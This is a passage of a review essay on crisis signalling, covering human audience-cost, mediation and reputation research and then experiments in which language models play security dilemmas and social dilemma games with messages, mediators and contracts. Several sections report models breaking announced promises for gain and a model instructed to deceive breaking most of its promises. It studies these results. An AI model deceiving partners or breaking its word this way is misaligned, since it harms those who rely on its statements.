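*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters punish empty threats. Tomz ran experiments within public opinion surveys, in which respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president stays out of the conflict. In the other, he threatens to push the invaders back and then does nothing. American troops stay at home and the invasion succeeds in both versions, so if respondents think worse of the second president, the threat must be the reason.

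Tomz found that people thought worse of a president who escalated and then backed down. This penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further.

Tomz's comparison shows that audience costs exist, but not that they are large enough to make a leader fight. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the political cost of backing down with that of going to war. If a president would lose more approval by fighting an unpopular war than by backing down, the audience cost is too small to make the threat credible. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

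Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard made a broader objection in 2011. They looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found very few. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters who cared about national honour mostly did so whether or not their leader had made an explicit threat. The authoritarian governments that received such threats did not reason about them as the theory assumes.

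Tomz's respondents judged two presidents who differed only in what they had said. Real voters also judge whether the policy was sensible, and may be relieved when a leader breaks a reckless promise. Snyder and Borghard's evidence suggests that voters usually care more about the policy than about the broken promise.

Defenders of the theory can reply that empty threats should be rare if audience costs work. In the model by Sawada and colleagues, leaders who face a large enough audience cost never incur it, because those who would back down do not make the threat. Historians would then find few punished leaders even if the fear of punishment shaped every crisis. This reply explains the shortage of cases well, but it does not address the point about authoritarian governments, because an audience cost can make a threat credible only if the rival knows about it.

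Sawada and colleagues cite a range of studies consistent with audience costs, but find less evidence that the costs are usually large enough to commit a leader to fight. Their reasons for doubt include work by Snyder and Borghard, work by Katagiri and Min, and a 2012 study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. The size of the costs matters because, in their model, small audience costs encourage bluffing.

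### Mediators and the cases they take

About a third of international crises since the First World War have involved a mediator, and the share was almost two-thirds between 1990 and 1996. *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) describes mediation ranging from hosting talks to heavy-handed efforts to change what each side stands to gain from an agreement. The mediator in the model by Hörner and colleagues, who has no money or army, belongs near the lighter end of this range.

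*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical data with experiments on human subjects, and found that compromise was more common in the historical crises that had a mediator. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) used data on crises between 1918 and 2001 to compare three styles of mediation. In facilitation, the mediator helps the sides communicate; in formulation, the mediator proposes terms; and in manipulation, the mediator applies pressure or offers rewards. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the sides reached a formal agreement and on whether the crisis abated. Facilitation did the most to reduce tension in the long run.

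*Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008), which covers the same period, offers a reason why a successful mediator may leave a fragile peace. Suppose two states each need at least 0.55 of a prize worth 1 to prefer peace to war. No division satisfies both, but a mediator can close the gap with aid worth 0.05 to each side. If the mediator loses interest and the aid ends, or one side grows stronger and wants more, the agreement no longer reflects what the two states could get by fighting. Beardsley concludes that mediation helps the sides settle in the short run but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone.

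Mediators do not enter crises at random, which makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. For example, 80 percent of 50 easy crises might end in a settlement without help, but only 20 percent of 50 hard ones. If a mediator raises the chance of a settlement by 10 percentage points in any crisis, and mediators enter 40 of the hard crises and 10 of the easy ones, then 42 percent of the mediated crises would end in a settlement, compared with 68 percent of the others. Mediation would look harmful even though it raised the chance of a settlement in every crisis mediators entered.

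Selection can also make mediation look more effective than it is. Governments that have already decided to compromise may invite a mediator for political cover, and the mediator then gets credit for a settlement that would have happened anyway. Selection could also explain part of Beardsley's result on durability. If some disputes reach an agreement only because a mediator stepped in, mediated agreements will include more of the disputes that were likely to flare up again. Researchers can adjust for measured differences between crises, but a mediator may choose a case because of something the dataset leaves out. An experiment that assigns mediators at random avoids this problem.

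### Reputation for toughness

Tingley and Walter (2011) used the same game of defenders and challengers in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*. At Princeton's social science laboratory, some groups played with four challengers per defender and others with eight. Each group repeated the game four times, and participants earned between $18 and $30.

Defenders who faced eight challengers were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than defenders who faced four. The prediction was the opposite, because a weak defender has more reason to fight the first challenger if seven others are watching than if three are. In theory, weak defenders with eight challengers should always fight the first three, and those three should therefore stay out, but neither happened. First-round challengers went ahead at very high rates in both versions, and did so more than 80 percent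 of the time when there were four challengers.

People still fought for their reputations. When Tingley and Walter ran a single-round version, with no reputation to protect, weak defenders fought only 8 percent of the time. With eight challengers and some practice, they fought the first one about half the time. One participant explained that it "took a while to figure out" that fighting early would keep later challengers away. Others always took the option that gave them the most points in the current round, and nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation.

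Later challengers usually stayed out if the defender had never backed down, and usually went ahead if it had. Weak defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones. This comparison can't establish that fighting early caused the later gains, because defenders chose whether to fight, and those who fought early may have been better players in general. The low rate of fighting in the single-round game is stronger evidence that the prospect of later challengers makes people more aggressive.

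The game does not reward being trustworthy. A challenger learns only whether the defender will fight, so only a reputation for toughness is useful. The experiment therefore does not test whether a visible record would make people more peaceful if they were looking for partners.

Scholars disagree about whether reputations for toughness matter between real states. Jonathan Mercer, Daryl Press, and Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found in separate studies that leaders who backed down in one crisis did not seem to suffer for it in the next. But Barbara Walter found that governments with a reputation for toughness deterred later separatists. Some evidence suggests that other kinds of reputation matter too. Sartori found that governments known for honesty negotiated more effectively, and Tomz found that they got better loans.

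The sceptics rely partly on what leaders said when assessing an opponent. Leaders in repeated crises, such as those over Berlin, talked more about the opponent's capabilities and resolve than about its past behaviour. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that this method is biased against finding an effect of past behaviour. A leader who calls an opponent resolute may have formed that opinion from the opponent's past behaviour without mentioning it.

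Laboratory experiments also make a defender's reputation unusually easy to judge. Every challenger knows that the defender's preferences are the same as in the last round, and sees exactly what the defender did. When a real government backs down, onlookers can attribute this to a weak army or to a dispute that was not worth a war, and expect it to behave differently next time. Payne's simulation is closer to the laboratory in this respect because it includes a panel of the rival's past conduct.

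### Which findings are firm

The two best-supported results are that a visible record has an effect in the laboratory and that empty threats carry a penalty in surveys. Free threats had a large effect on first-round challengers, but that result comes from sixteen challengers in one experiment. All of these experiments used students or ordinary citizens, and national leaders may behave differently.

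The claims about real crises are more contested. Scholars still disagree about whether audience costs ever bind a leader and whether states judge each other by their conduct in earlier disputes. Mediated crises end in compromise more often than unmediated ones, but it is uncertain how much of this difference mediators cause, and the agreements may not last. The best evidence on private channels comes from two Cold War crises between the same governments. It shows that leaders can use such a channel to make both concessions and credible threats, but it does not show that having one lowers the risk of war.

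## Games that let models send messages before they act

In Tingley and Walter's laboratory experiment, threats deterred many first-round challengers, even though bluffers could send the same threats without penalty. Language models also tend to play more peacefully when a game lets them send messages, but the content of the messages may not be the reason. The prompt has to describe the message channel, and that description may itself change how a model plays. A model may also plan differently because it expects to talk later, or extra text may make its choices more consistent whatever it says. Chupilkin's security dilemma game, the closest of these games to a crisis between states, shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

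### Four versions of one security dilemma

Chupilkin compared his two-player baseline with three other versions, one that lets the players read each other's messages, one that adds a third player, and one that tells the two players the game will last exactly ten periods. Every game stops after ten periods if nobody has attacked, but the other prompts say only that the number of periods is unknown. He ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the totals he reports with one model left out at a time.

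| Model | Baseline | Messages | Third player | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| All four | 65 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

Messages lowered the war rate by an average of 22.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.8, giving a plausible range of about 11 to 34 points. Most of the drop came from GPT-5 Mini, whose rate fell by 45 points, and Gemini, whose rate fell by 40. Chance would rarely produce gaps that large in 20 games. GPT-5's rate fell by 5 points, a difference of one game, and Sonnet's could not fall because it had no wars in the baseline.

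Adding a third player raised the war rate by 16.3 points (standard error 4.7). The larger number of players explains some of this, but individual players also became more likely to attack. The share of players who attacked at some point was 49 percent in the baseline, 62 percent in the three-player version, and 26 percent with messages.

Telling the players when the game would end had the largest effect, an increase of 35 points (standard error 4.5). Even Sonnet went to war in all 20 of its games. The models' written reasoning often works backwards from the last period. In period 10 there is no future cooperation left to protect, so both sides should attack. Restraint in period 9 therefore cannot secure peace in period 10, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Sixty of the 80 wars began in period 1, consistent with this reasoning, but 18 began between periods 3 and 9. Chupilkin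 did not combine messages with a third player or a known end, so his games do not show whether messages reduce war where it is most likely.

### A reduction that came before the messages

Chupilkin's game produced fewer wars when players could send messages, but the drop came in period 1, and no player can read a message until period 2. In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in period 1, compared with 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages. This timing makes it hard to believe his conclusion that messages reduced war by letting the players signal their intentions, reciprocate and build trust.

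After period 1, there was very little conflict left for messages to prevent. Of the 29 baseline games that were still peaceful, 28 stayed peaceful to the end, even though the players could not read messages from each other. In the version with messages, 46 of 47 did. Any effect of the messages' content after period 1 is therefore limited to the difference between those two proportions, which is smaller than chance variation.

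The channel may still have caused the reduction through the prospect of talking. A model that predicts it can reassure its rival from period 2 onwards may also predict that peace is likely to last, which makes an immediate attack less attractive.

Some models may also have misunderstood when their messages would arrive. GPT-5 Mini kept sending "I will do DO_NOTHING this period. Will you do the same?", but its rival could read the question only after the period was over. A model that believes its promise will arrive in time may hold back because it expects the other side to respond.

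The wording of the prompt may simply have made cooperation seem like the expected behaviour. Readers can't rule this out because Chupilkin's annex includes the baseline prompt but not the one that describes the channel. The baseline prompt already includes a request for a "message" without specifying who will read it, so some baseline players may have treated their rival as the reader. The difference in period 1 was the description of the channel. A version that announced a channel but never delivered the messages would help to separate the effect of the description from the effect of the exchange.

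Only the two rivals can read the channel Chupilkin calls public, so it works as a private one. A third player could have seen messages in the three-player version, but that version had no readable messages. His study therefore can't be used to compare private and public talk.

The messages show how the models try to use the channel. In one game GPT-5 proposed that neither side should attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". This would protect both sides from the worst outcome, which is being attacked while doing nothing. But the rule is cheap talk, and a player planning a surprise attack would agree to it too. Rules of this kind made up 29 percent of GPT-5's messages, while 49 percent openly argued for attack. Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership in 37 percent of its messages, and Gemini appealed to shared long-term gains in 36 percent.

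These percentages count messages rather than games, so longer games count for more. A game that stays peaceful for ten periods produces 20 messages, and one that ends in period 1 produces two. GPT-5's proposals for rules could have come almost entirely from its two peaceful games. The same problem affects the private reasoning, where references to trust and signalling rose from 5 percent of entries in the baseline to 14 percent with messages. Games that stay peaceful longer produce more entries about keeping the peace, whatever caused the peace.

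### Repairing a breakdown

A message that arrives a round late can still be useful if the game continues after an attack. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Google's Gemma 3 play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which the program reversed one move in ten at random. Defecting was the equivalent of an attack, and players could not tell whether a rival's defection was deliberate.

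After a mutual defection, two players with no special instructions returned to cooperation 22 percent of the time when they could send messages and 9 percent of the time when they could not. In one game, a player told its rival that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and both then did.

This resembles a military accident or a misread order, where each government must decide whether the other acted deliberately. Chupilkin's game ends at the first attack, so it leaves no room for repair. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that a player instructed to deceive used the channel to promise cooperation and then broke 84 percent of those promises. Its rivals could punish it by defecting in return, and such pairs mostly ended in mutual defection.

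### Messages that arrive in time

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had each player write one short sentence and revealed both sentences before either player moved. They used four small open models, four two-player games and six cover stories, one of them about relations between two nations. They ran each combination 100 times with messages and 100 times without, for a total of 19,200 ten-round games.

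The main measure is how often a player changes its action from one round to the next. This rate fell from 63.8 percent without messages to 18.9 percent with them. It measures steadiness rather than restraint, because a player that attacks in every round would have a rate of zero, as would one that never attacks.

The switching rate without messages is also unusually high. A player that chooses at random each round, taking one action with probability p, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched more than 90 percent of the time. Most of their players alternated between the two actions for all ten rounds, even in a game where one action is better whatever the other player does. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would produce this pattern. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage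 points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Much of the headline effect therefore comes from two small models alternating less.

The separate results for the prisoner's dilemma are more relevant to escalation. Players cooperated in 59 percent of moves without messages and 82 percent with them. The share of rounds in which at least one player defected, the nearest equivalent to a war in Chupilkin's game, fell from 58 to 28 percent. All four models cooperated more with messages, with gains from 9 percentage points for Falcon to 47 for Qwen.

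The prompt did little to encourage this. In it, Lorè and colleagues told the players to read messages critically, reminded them that promises were not binding, and forbade them to reveal which action they would choose. However, the cooperative action was always labeled A and listed first. If messages simply made the models settle on the first option, the result would also look like cooperation, and the researchers did not rerun the games with the labels swapped.

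Messages made play clearly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, and clearly less steady in five. All five involved stories about friends or colleagues. In the story about two nations, messages steadied play by all four models in the prisoner's dilemma, but only by Qwen and Granite in the stag hunt.

In theory, talk should help most in a stag hunt, and a small pilot study fits that prediction. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, allowed one-word messages in a four-player stag hunt. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent among four different models, and from 52.2 to 100 percent in a group made up of two same-family pairs. But in the study by Lorè and colleagues, talk also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, by slightly more than in the stag hunt. The models in that study did not know when the game would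 end, which can make it worthwhile to keep a promise of restraint.

### Content, presence and attribution

To find out what in a message makes a model's choices steadier, Lorè and colleagues replayed each decision from finished games. They kept the history and rules the same, changed only the text just before the move, and recorded the probability that the model would choose A.

They used these probabilities to calculate how often two successive choices would differ. If a model chooses A with probability 0.6 in both rounds, its choices differ 48 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent if the probability is 0.9. The table shows how many percentage points each text reduced this figure by, compared with no message. A negative number means the text made the model's choices differ more often.

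| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Player's own message, presented as the rival's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rival's message, presented as the player's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Unrelated text without a sender | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the rival's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

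The unrelated text consisted of remarks such as "The sky is blue" and "Seven is odd". It had more than half the effect of a real message in Qwen, and slightly more effect than a real message in Falcon. Text can therefore steady a model even when it is unrelated. In Qwen, unrelated text mainly made each choice less random. A real message did that too, but also reduced how much the probability of choosing A changed between rounds.

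Attribution made a large difference. The same irrelevant remarks made all four models less steady when they appeared under the rival's name than when they had no sender, perhaps because a remark about something like the colour of the sky is hard to interpret when it comes from a rival. Qwen's own words worked as well as the rival's real message if they carried the rival's name, so the effect apparently required a sensible message attributed to the rival, whether or not the rival had written it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rival was a copy of the same model and may have written much the same sentence.

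The content of the messages also mattered. When messages were attributed to the rival, a real message steadied every model 5 to 21 points more than irrelevant remarks did. However, Gemma and Granite were only about as steady with a real message as with no message.

Having a channel cut Granite's switching by 74 points over whole games, but the latest message had no effect in the replays. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect built up through earlier messages or through the model's commitment to what it had said. The instructions could also explain it, because every replay kept the part of the prompt that describes the channel, while the original games without messages had a much shorter prompt. The replays therefore don't show how much a model changes its behaviour simply because the rules mention messages, a question that Chupilkin's first period also leaves open.

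In another set of replays, Lorè and colleagues varied both the rival's last action and its message. The rival said either that it would seek a mutually beneficial outcome or that it would put its own score first. Gemma switched 12 points more often after the selfish message than after the cooperative one if the rival had just chosen A, but 24 points less often if it had just chosen B. In the other models, the message's effect also depended on the rival's last action, though only slightly in Qwen.

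A message may destabilize a model's behavior when it conflicts with the sender's recent actions. If so, the effect of a message channel depends partly on what record of past actions the players can see, and an experiment that adds the channel and the record together cannot separate their effects.

In two of the models, Lorè and colleagues also located a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes cooperative messages from selfish ones. They removed it each time the model chose an action in the prisoner's dilemma. At the layer where removal had the largest effect, Qwen's switching rose from 6 to 70 percent. This shows that the activity matters to steady play, but they did not remove a random pattern for comparison, so removing other activity might have a similar effect.

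### How often models keep a promise

Messages are more useful if the players keep their word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games with groups of three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its move. Averaged across games and models, the move differed from the announcement 56.6 percent of the time. The rate was 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 64 percent for GPT-5, 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

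Some of these broken promises helped everyone. In one game, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two and the others have announced four each. Keeping the promise destroys the lake, while catching one fish saves it and leaves the model better off. Models broke their promises 73 percent of the time when doing so benefited them without hurting the group, and 38 percent of the time when it benefited them but hurt the group.

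The second kind of opportunity is the one that matters for a promise of restraint, and some models took it reliably even though the average was 38 percent. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, each diner can order a cheap or an expensive dish. With five diners, the expensive dish is worth 5 more to the person who orders it and adds 6 to the bill, of which that person pays only 1.20. So ordering it is always better for the individual and worse for the group, like attacking in a prisoner's dilemma.

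In this game, GPT-5 broke every promise to order the cheap dish. It broke only 50 percent of its announcements overall because in half of the scenarios the announcement was the expensive dish, which it had no reason to change. In a similar game about contributing to a common pool, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen model broke every promise to contribute anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 50 to 60 percent of these promises, and the smaller Qwen model broke none.

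Shi and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons models gave in 20,428 cases where they broke a promise. About half of these explanations did not mention the promise. The share was 83 percent for GPT-5-mini and 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which more often discussed the lack of enforcement or the strategic use of announcements. They describe the typical case as unreflective optimisation rather than deliberate deception. But the prompt asked only for brief reasons, and a model can take a promise into account without writing about it.

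The design gave the models little reason to keep their word. Shi and colleagues chose the promises themselves so that every model would face the same situations. The system prompt told the model to maximise its outcome, and there was no later round in which anyone could retaliate. A rational, self-interested player would therefore break every unprofitable promise, so it is surprising that some models kept some of them.

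Promises look more reliable when models write their own and the game continues. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, players without special instructions broke only 1.1 percent of their promises to cooperate. But they wrote each message after choosing their move, which makes it easy for the two to match. The studies also used different models, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from models writing their own promises and how much from repeated play. Payne's nuclear crises, where models choose their own signals and face the same rival again, provide another measure of the gap between what models say and do.

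### Who can see the message

One experiment does vary who can read the messages. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model play a game with a common pool. Each player receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes a token gets only 0.32 of it back, but if everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

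Seyedin and colleagues ran the game with no messages, with public messages that all five players could read, with private messages to one chosen recipient, and with both kinds. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Model | None | Public | Private | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
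| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

The cooperation rate, counting any contribution above zero as cooperation, was 59 percent with no messages, 92 percent with public messages, 70 percent with private messages and 92 percent with both. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that public messages create norms, while private messages encourage side deals and promises that nobody can enforce.

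A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that a public message reaches four other players and a private one reaches only one. A player who wants to coordinate the whole group by private message needs four rounds to contact everybody, by which time the others have moved four times. Two rivals in a crisis do not have this problem, because a private message reaches the only other decision-maker. The experiment therefore shows that a group benefits when messages reach more of its members, but it does not show that secrecy harms two rivals.

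The figures for individual models are also unstable. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5 percent) than with none (55.5 percent), which Seyedin and colleagues present as evidence that private talk can be worse than silence. But in another batch with no messages and no other change to the game, Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time. The difference between the two no-message batches was larger than the apparent effect of private messages. Each condition had only five trials, and the paper reports no measure of the variation between them. The advantage of public messages over none is too large for this instability to explain, at least for Grok, but the harm from private ones may not be real.

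Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that deception is easier when messages go to a whole group, because no single partner has to call out the liar. A deceptive player did much better in their four-player game about keeping a shared resource clean, where messages went to everyone, than in their two-player prisoner's dilemma. Playing against three players instructed to be benevolent, it earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them. It often promised to clean and then harvested instead. But the two games also differ in the number of players, the payoffs, and whether the others can withhold the benefit from someone who cheats. Any of these differences could explain the result.

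The board game Diplomacy seems a more promising test. Players represent European powers on the eve of the First World War, form alliances, and break them to gain territory. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of online games between people, reports that players usually talk one-on-one but can also talk in public. Language models have played the game for several years. Meta's Cicero did well against people in 2022, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that the original work did not make clear whether Cicero's messages or its strategic planning explained this success.

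Two later studies compared games with and without negotiation. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the model under test always played France against six copies of a smaller model. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. The study suggests that alliances made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found something similar for o1, an earlier OpenAI model, which issued fewer orders and finished with less territory when negotiation was on. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline.

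If alliances restrain expansion, talking would have a peaceful effect. But a lower score can also mean that the model negotiated badly or lost track of its plans, and neither comparison includes a count of attacks. The o3 result compares two models, so part of the change could come from Kimi-K2 doing better. Turning negotiation off removes all talk, so that comparison can't show whether privacy matters.

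No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a private channel in a crisis between states played by language models. Kurizaki's argument that leaders can back down more easily when nobody else hears the threat therefore remains untested on these models. A test would need two rivals who read each other's messages before they move, and an onlooker whose reaction affects the rivals' payoffs. The onlooker would see the messages in one version of the game but not in the other.

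## Games that add a mediator, an enforceable contract or a record of past conduct

A message channel still lets players break their word, as GPT-5 often did in the games run by Shi and colleagues. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four arrangements that give players a better reason to cooperate: a mediator that chooses moves for them, an enforceable contract, a visible record of past conduct, and repeated play with the same partner. Earlier studies tested one arrangement at a time, in one or two games. *CoopEval* is therefore the best available comparison between institutions, although none of its games is about war.

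### Four dilemmas and six models

Each game is a social dilemma, in which the players do best as a group if they all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The public goods game is a three-player version of the common-pool game that Seyedin and colleagues used. Each player can keep a point or contribute it, and a contributor gets back only half of its own point.

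In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest more money in the second player's business, and the second decides whether to share the returns. The traveler's dilemma is a price war in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 points, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore gains by undercutting the other by 1, until both prices have fallen to 2.

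The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. They told each model to maximise its own points. They labelled the moves A0 and A1 and did not name the game, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

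Without a mediator, an enforceable contract or a record of past conduct, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it kept its point instead of contributing it in about 80 percent of public goods games.

In the repetition version, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation version, each player met new partners every round and saw those partners' last three rounds with other players. In a fuller reputation version, players also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, and how the partners before them had behaved.

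Tewolde and colleagues had the models design the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed a mediator or a contract, then voted for as many of the proposals as it liked. The program picked the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random, and the players played the game with it in place. A contract took effect only if every player signed it, and a mediator acted only for players that delegated their move to it.

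### The cooperation scores

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players earn 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games below are calculated from the average payoffs they report.

| Added feature | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
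| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative move adds 1 point to the players' combined total, so the score equals the share of moves that were cooperative. With a mediator, 17 percent of moves were defections. The closest equivalent to Chupilkin's war rate is the share of games with at least one defection, which was between 17 and 33 percent with a mediator, depending on how often the two players defected together. In the unmodified game, the range is 90 to 100 percent.

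The trust game score is less informative about good behaviour because it is the players' combined total, which depends only on whether the first player invests. A second player that keeps all the returns does not lower it.

Averaged across the games, contracts scored clearly higher than mediation, and mediation clearly higher than repetition. The lead for contracts comes mostly from the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the prisoner's dilemma, which most resembles a standoff between two rivals, all three scored between 0.77 and 0.84, and the gap between mediation and contracts is well within chance variation.

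Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players could sustain full cooperation under a mediator or a contract, and also under repetition or the fuller version of reputation if the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also stable in every case, because no player gains by being the only one to cooperate. Theory therefore does not predict this ranking, and the differences in the table reflect how well the models found and stuck to the cooperative outcome.

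### Why delegating is never worse

Adding the kind of mediator described earlier to a game with these payoffs gives each player three options. The mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player that delegates alone. The table shows a player's payoff from each option, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
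| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator gets a player the same payoff as defecting unless the rival also delegates. If the rival cooperates without delegating, the mediator defects for the player, who gets 3. If the rival defects, the mediator also defects and the player gets 1. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both and the player gets 2. Defecting against a rival that delegates gets the player only 1, because the mediator defects on behalf of a rival that delegates alone.

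Delegating is therefore at least as good as defecting in every case, and better in one. A player can delegate safely without trusting its rival, but it does have to trust the mediator. That is easier here because all the players know the mediator's rule in advance and the program carries it out.

The result depends on the mediator's threat to defect against any player that doesn't delegate. If the mediator instead cooperated on behalf of a player that delegates alone, a player whose rival delegates would get 3 by defecting and 2 by delegating, so the original dilemma would return.

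The traveler's dilemma and the trust game are less favourable to mediation because no mediator can make delegation the best choice regardless of what the rival does. A player therefore needs some confidence that the rival will delegate too.

### Contracts that pay for restraint

A contract in these games is a list of payments attached to moves. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, a player gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two fines cancel out. With any fine above 1 point, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

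Once both players have signed a contract, neither needs to guess what the other will do. With a mediator, a player gains from delegating only if its rival delegates too. This difference may explain why weaker models coped better with contracts than with mediators.

A contract can also move points from one player to another, so a high group score doesn't mean everyone benefited. Across the four games, the Gemini version without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. That figure varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous when a contract was in place.

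### What the models proposed and accepted

Most of the proposed mediators made it stable for everyone to delegate, meaning that no player could gain by being the only one to act for itself. The rate was 80 to 89 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22 percent lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of the latter games, Qwen's in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

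Contracts were held to a stricter test, which they passed if cooperating was at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did. Proposals passed 94 percent of the time in the public goods game and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because the contract attaches the same payments to both players, although their roles differ. Claude's proposals passed 83 percent of the time in that game, and the other models' passed between 50 and 67 percent.

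Bad proposals did limited damage because voting filtered them out, and one good design was often enough for the whole group to cooperate. In most games, at least one proposal won approval from every player 70 to 90 percent of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game.

Players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". With a mediator, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen scored 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87.

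Unreliable delegation matters more as the number of players grows. If each player delegates 80 percent of the time, both players delegate in 64 percent of two-player games, but all three do in only 51 percent of three-player games. This probably explains part of the mediator's lower score in the public goods game, and is a reason to be cautious about using such a mediator in a crisis involving several states.

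### When users switch to better models

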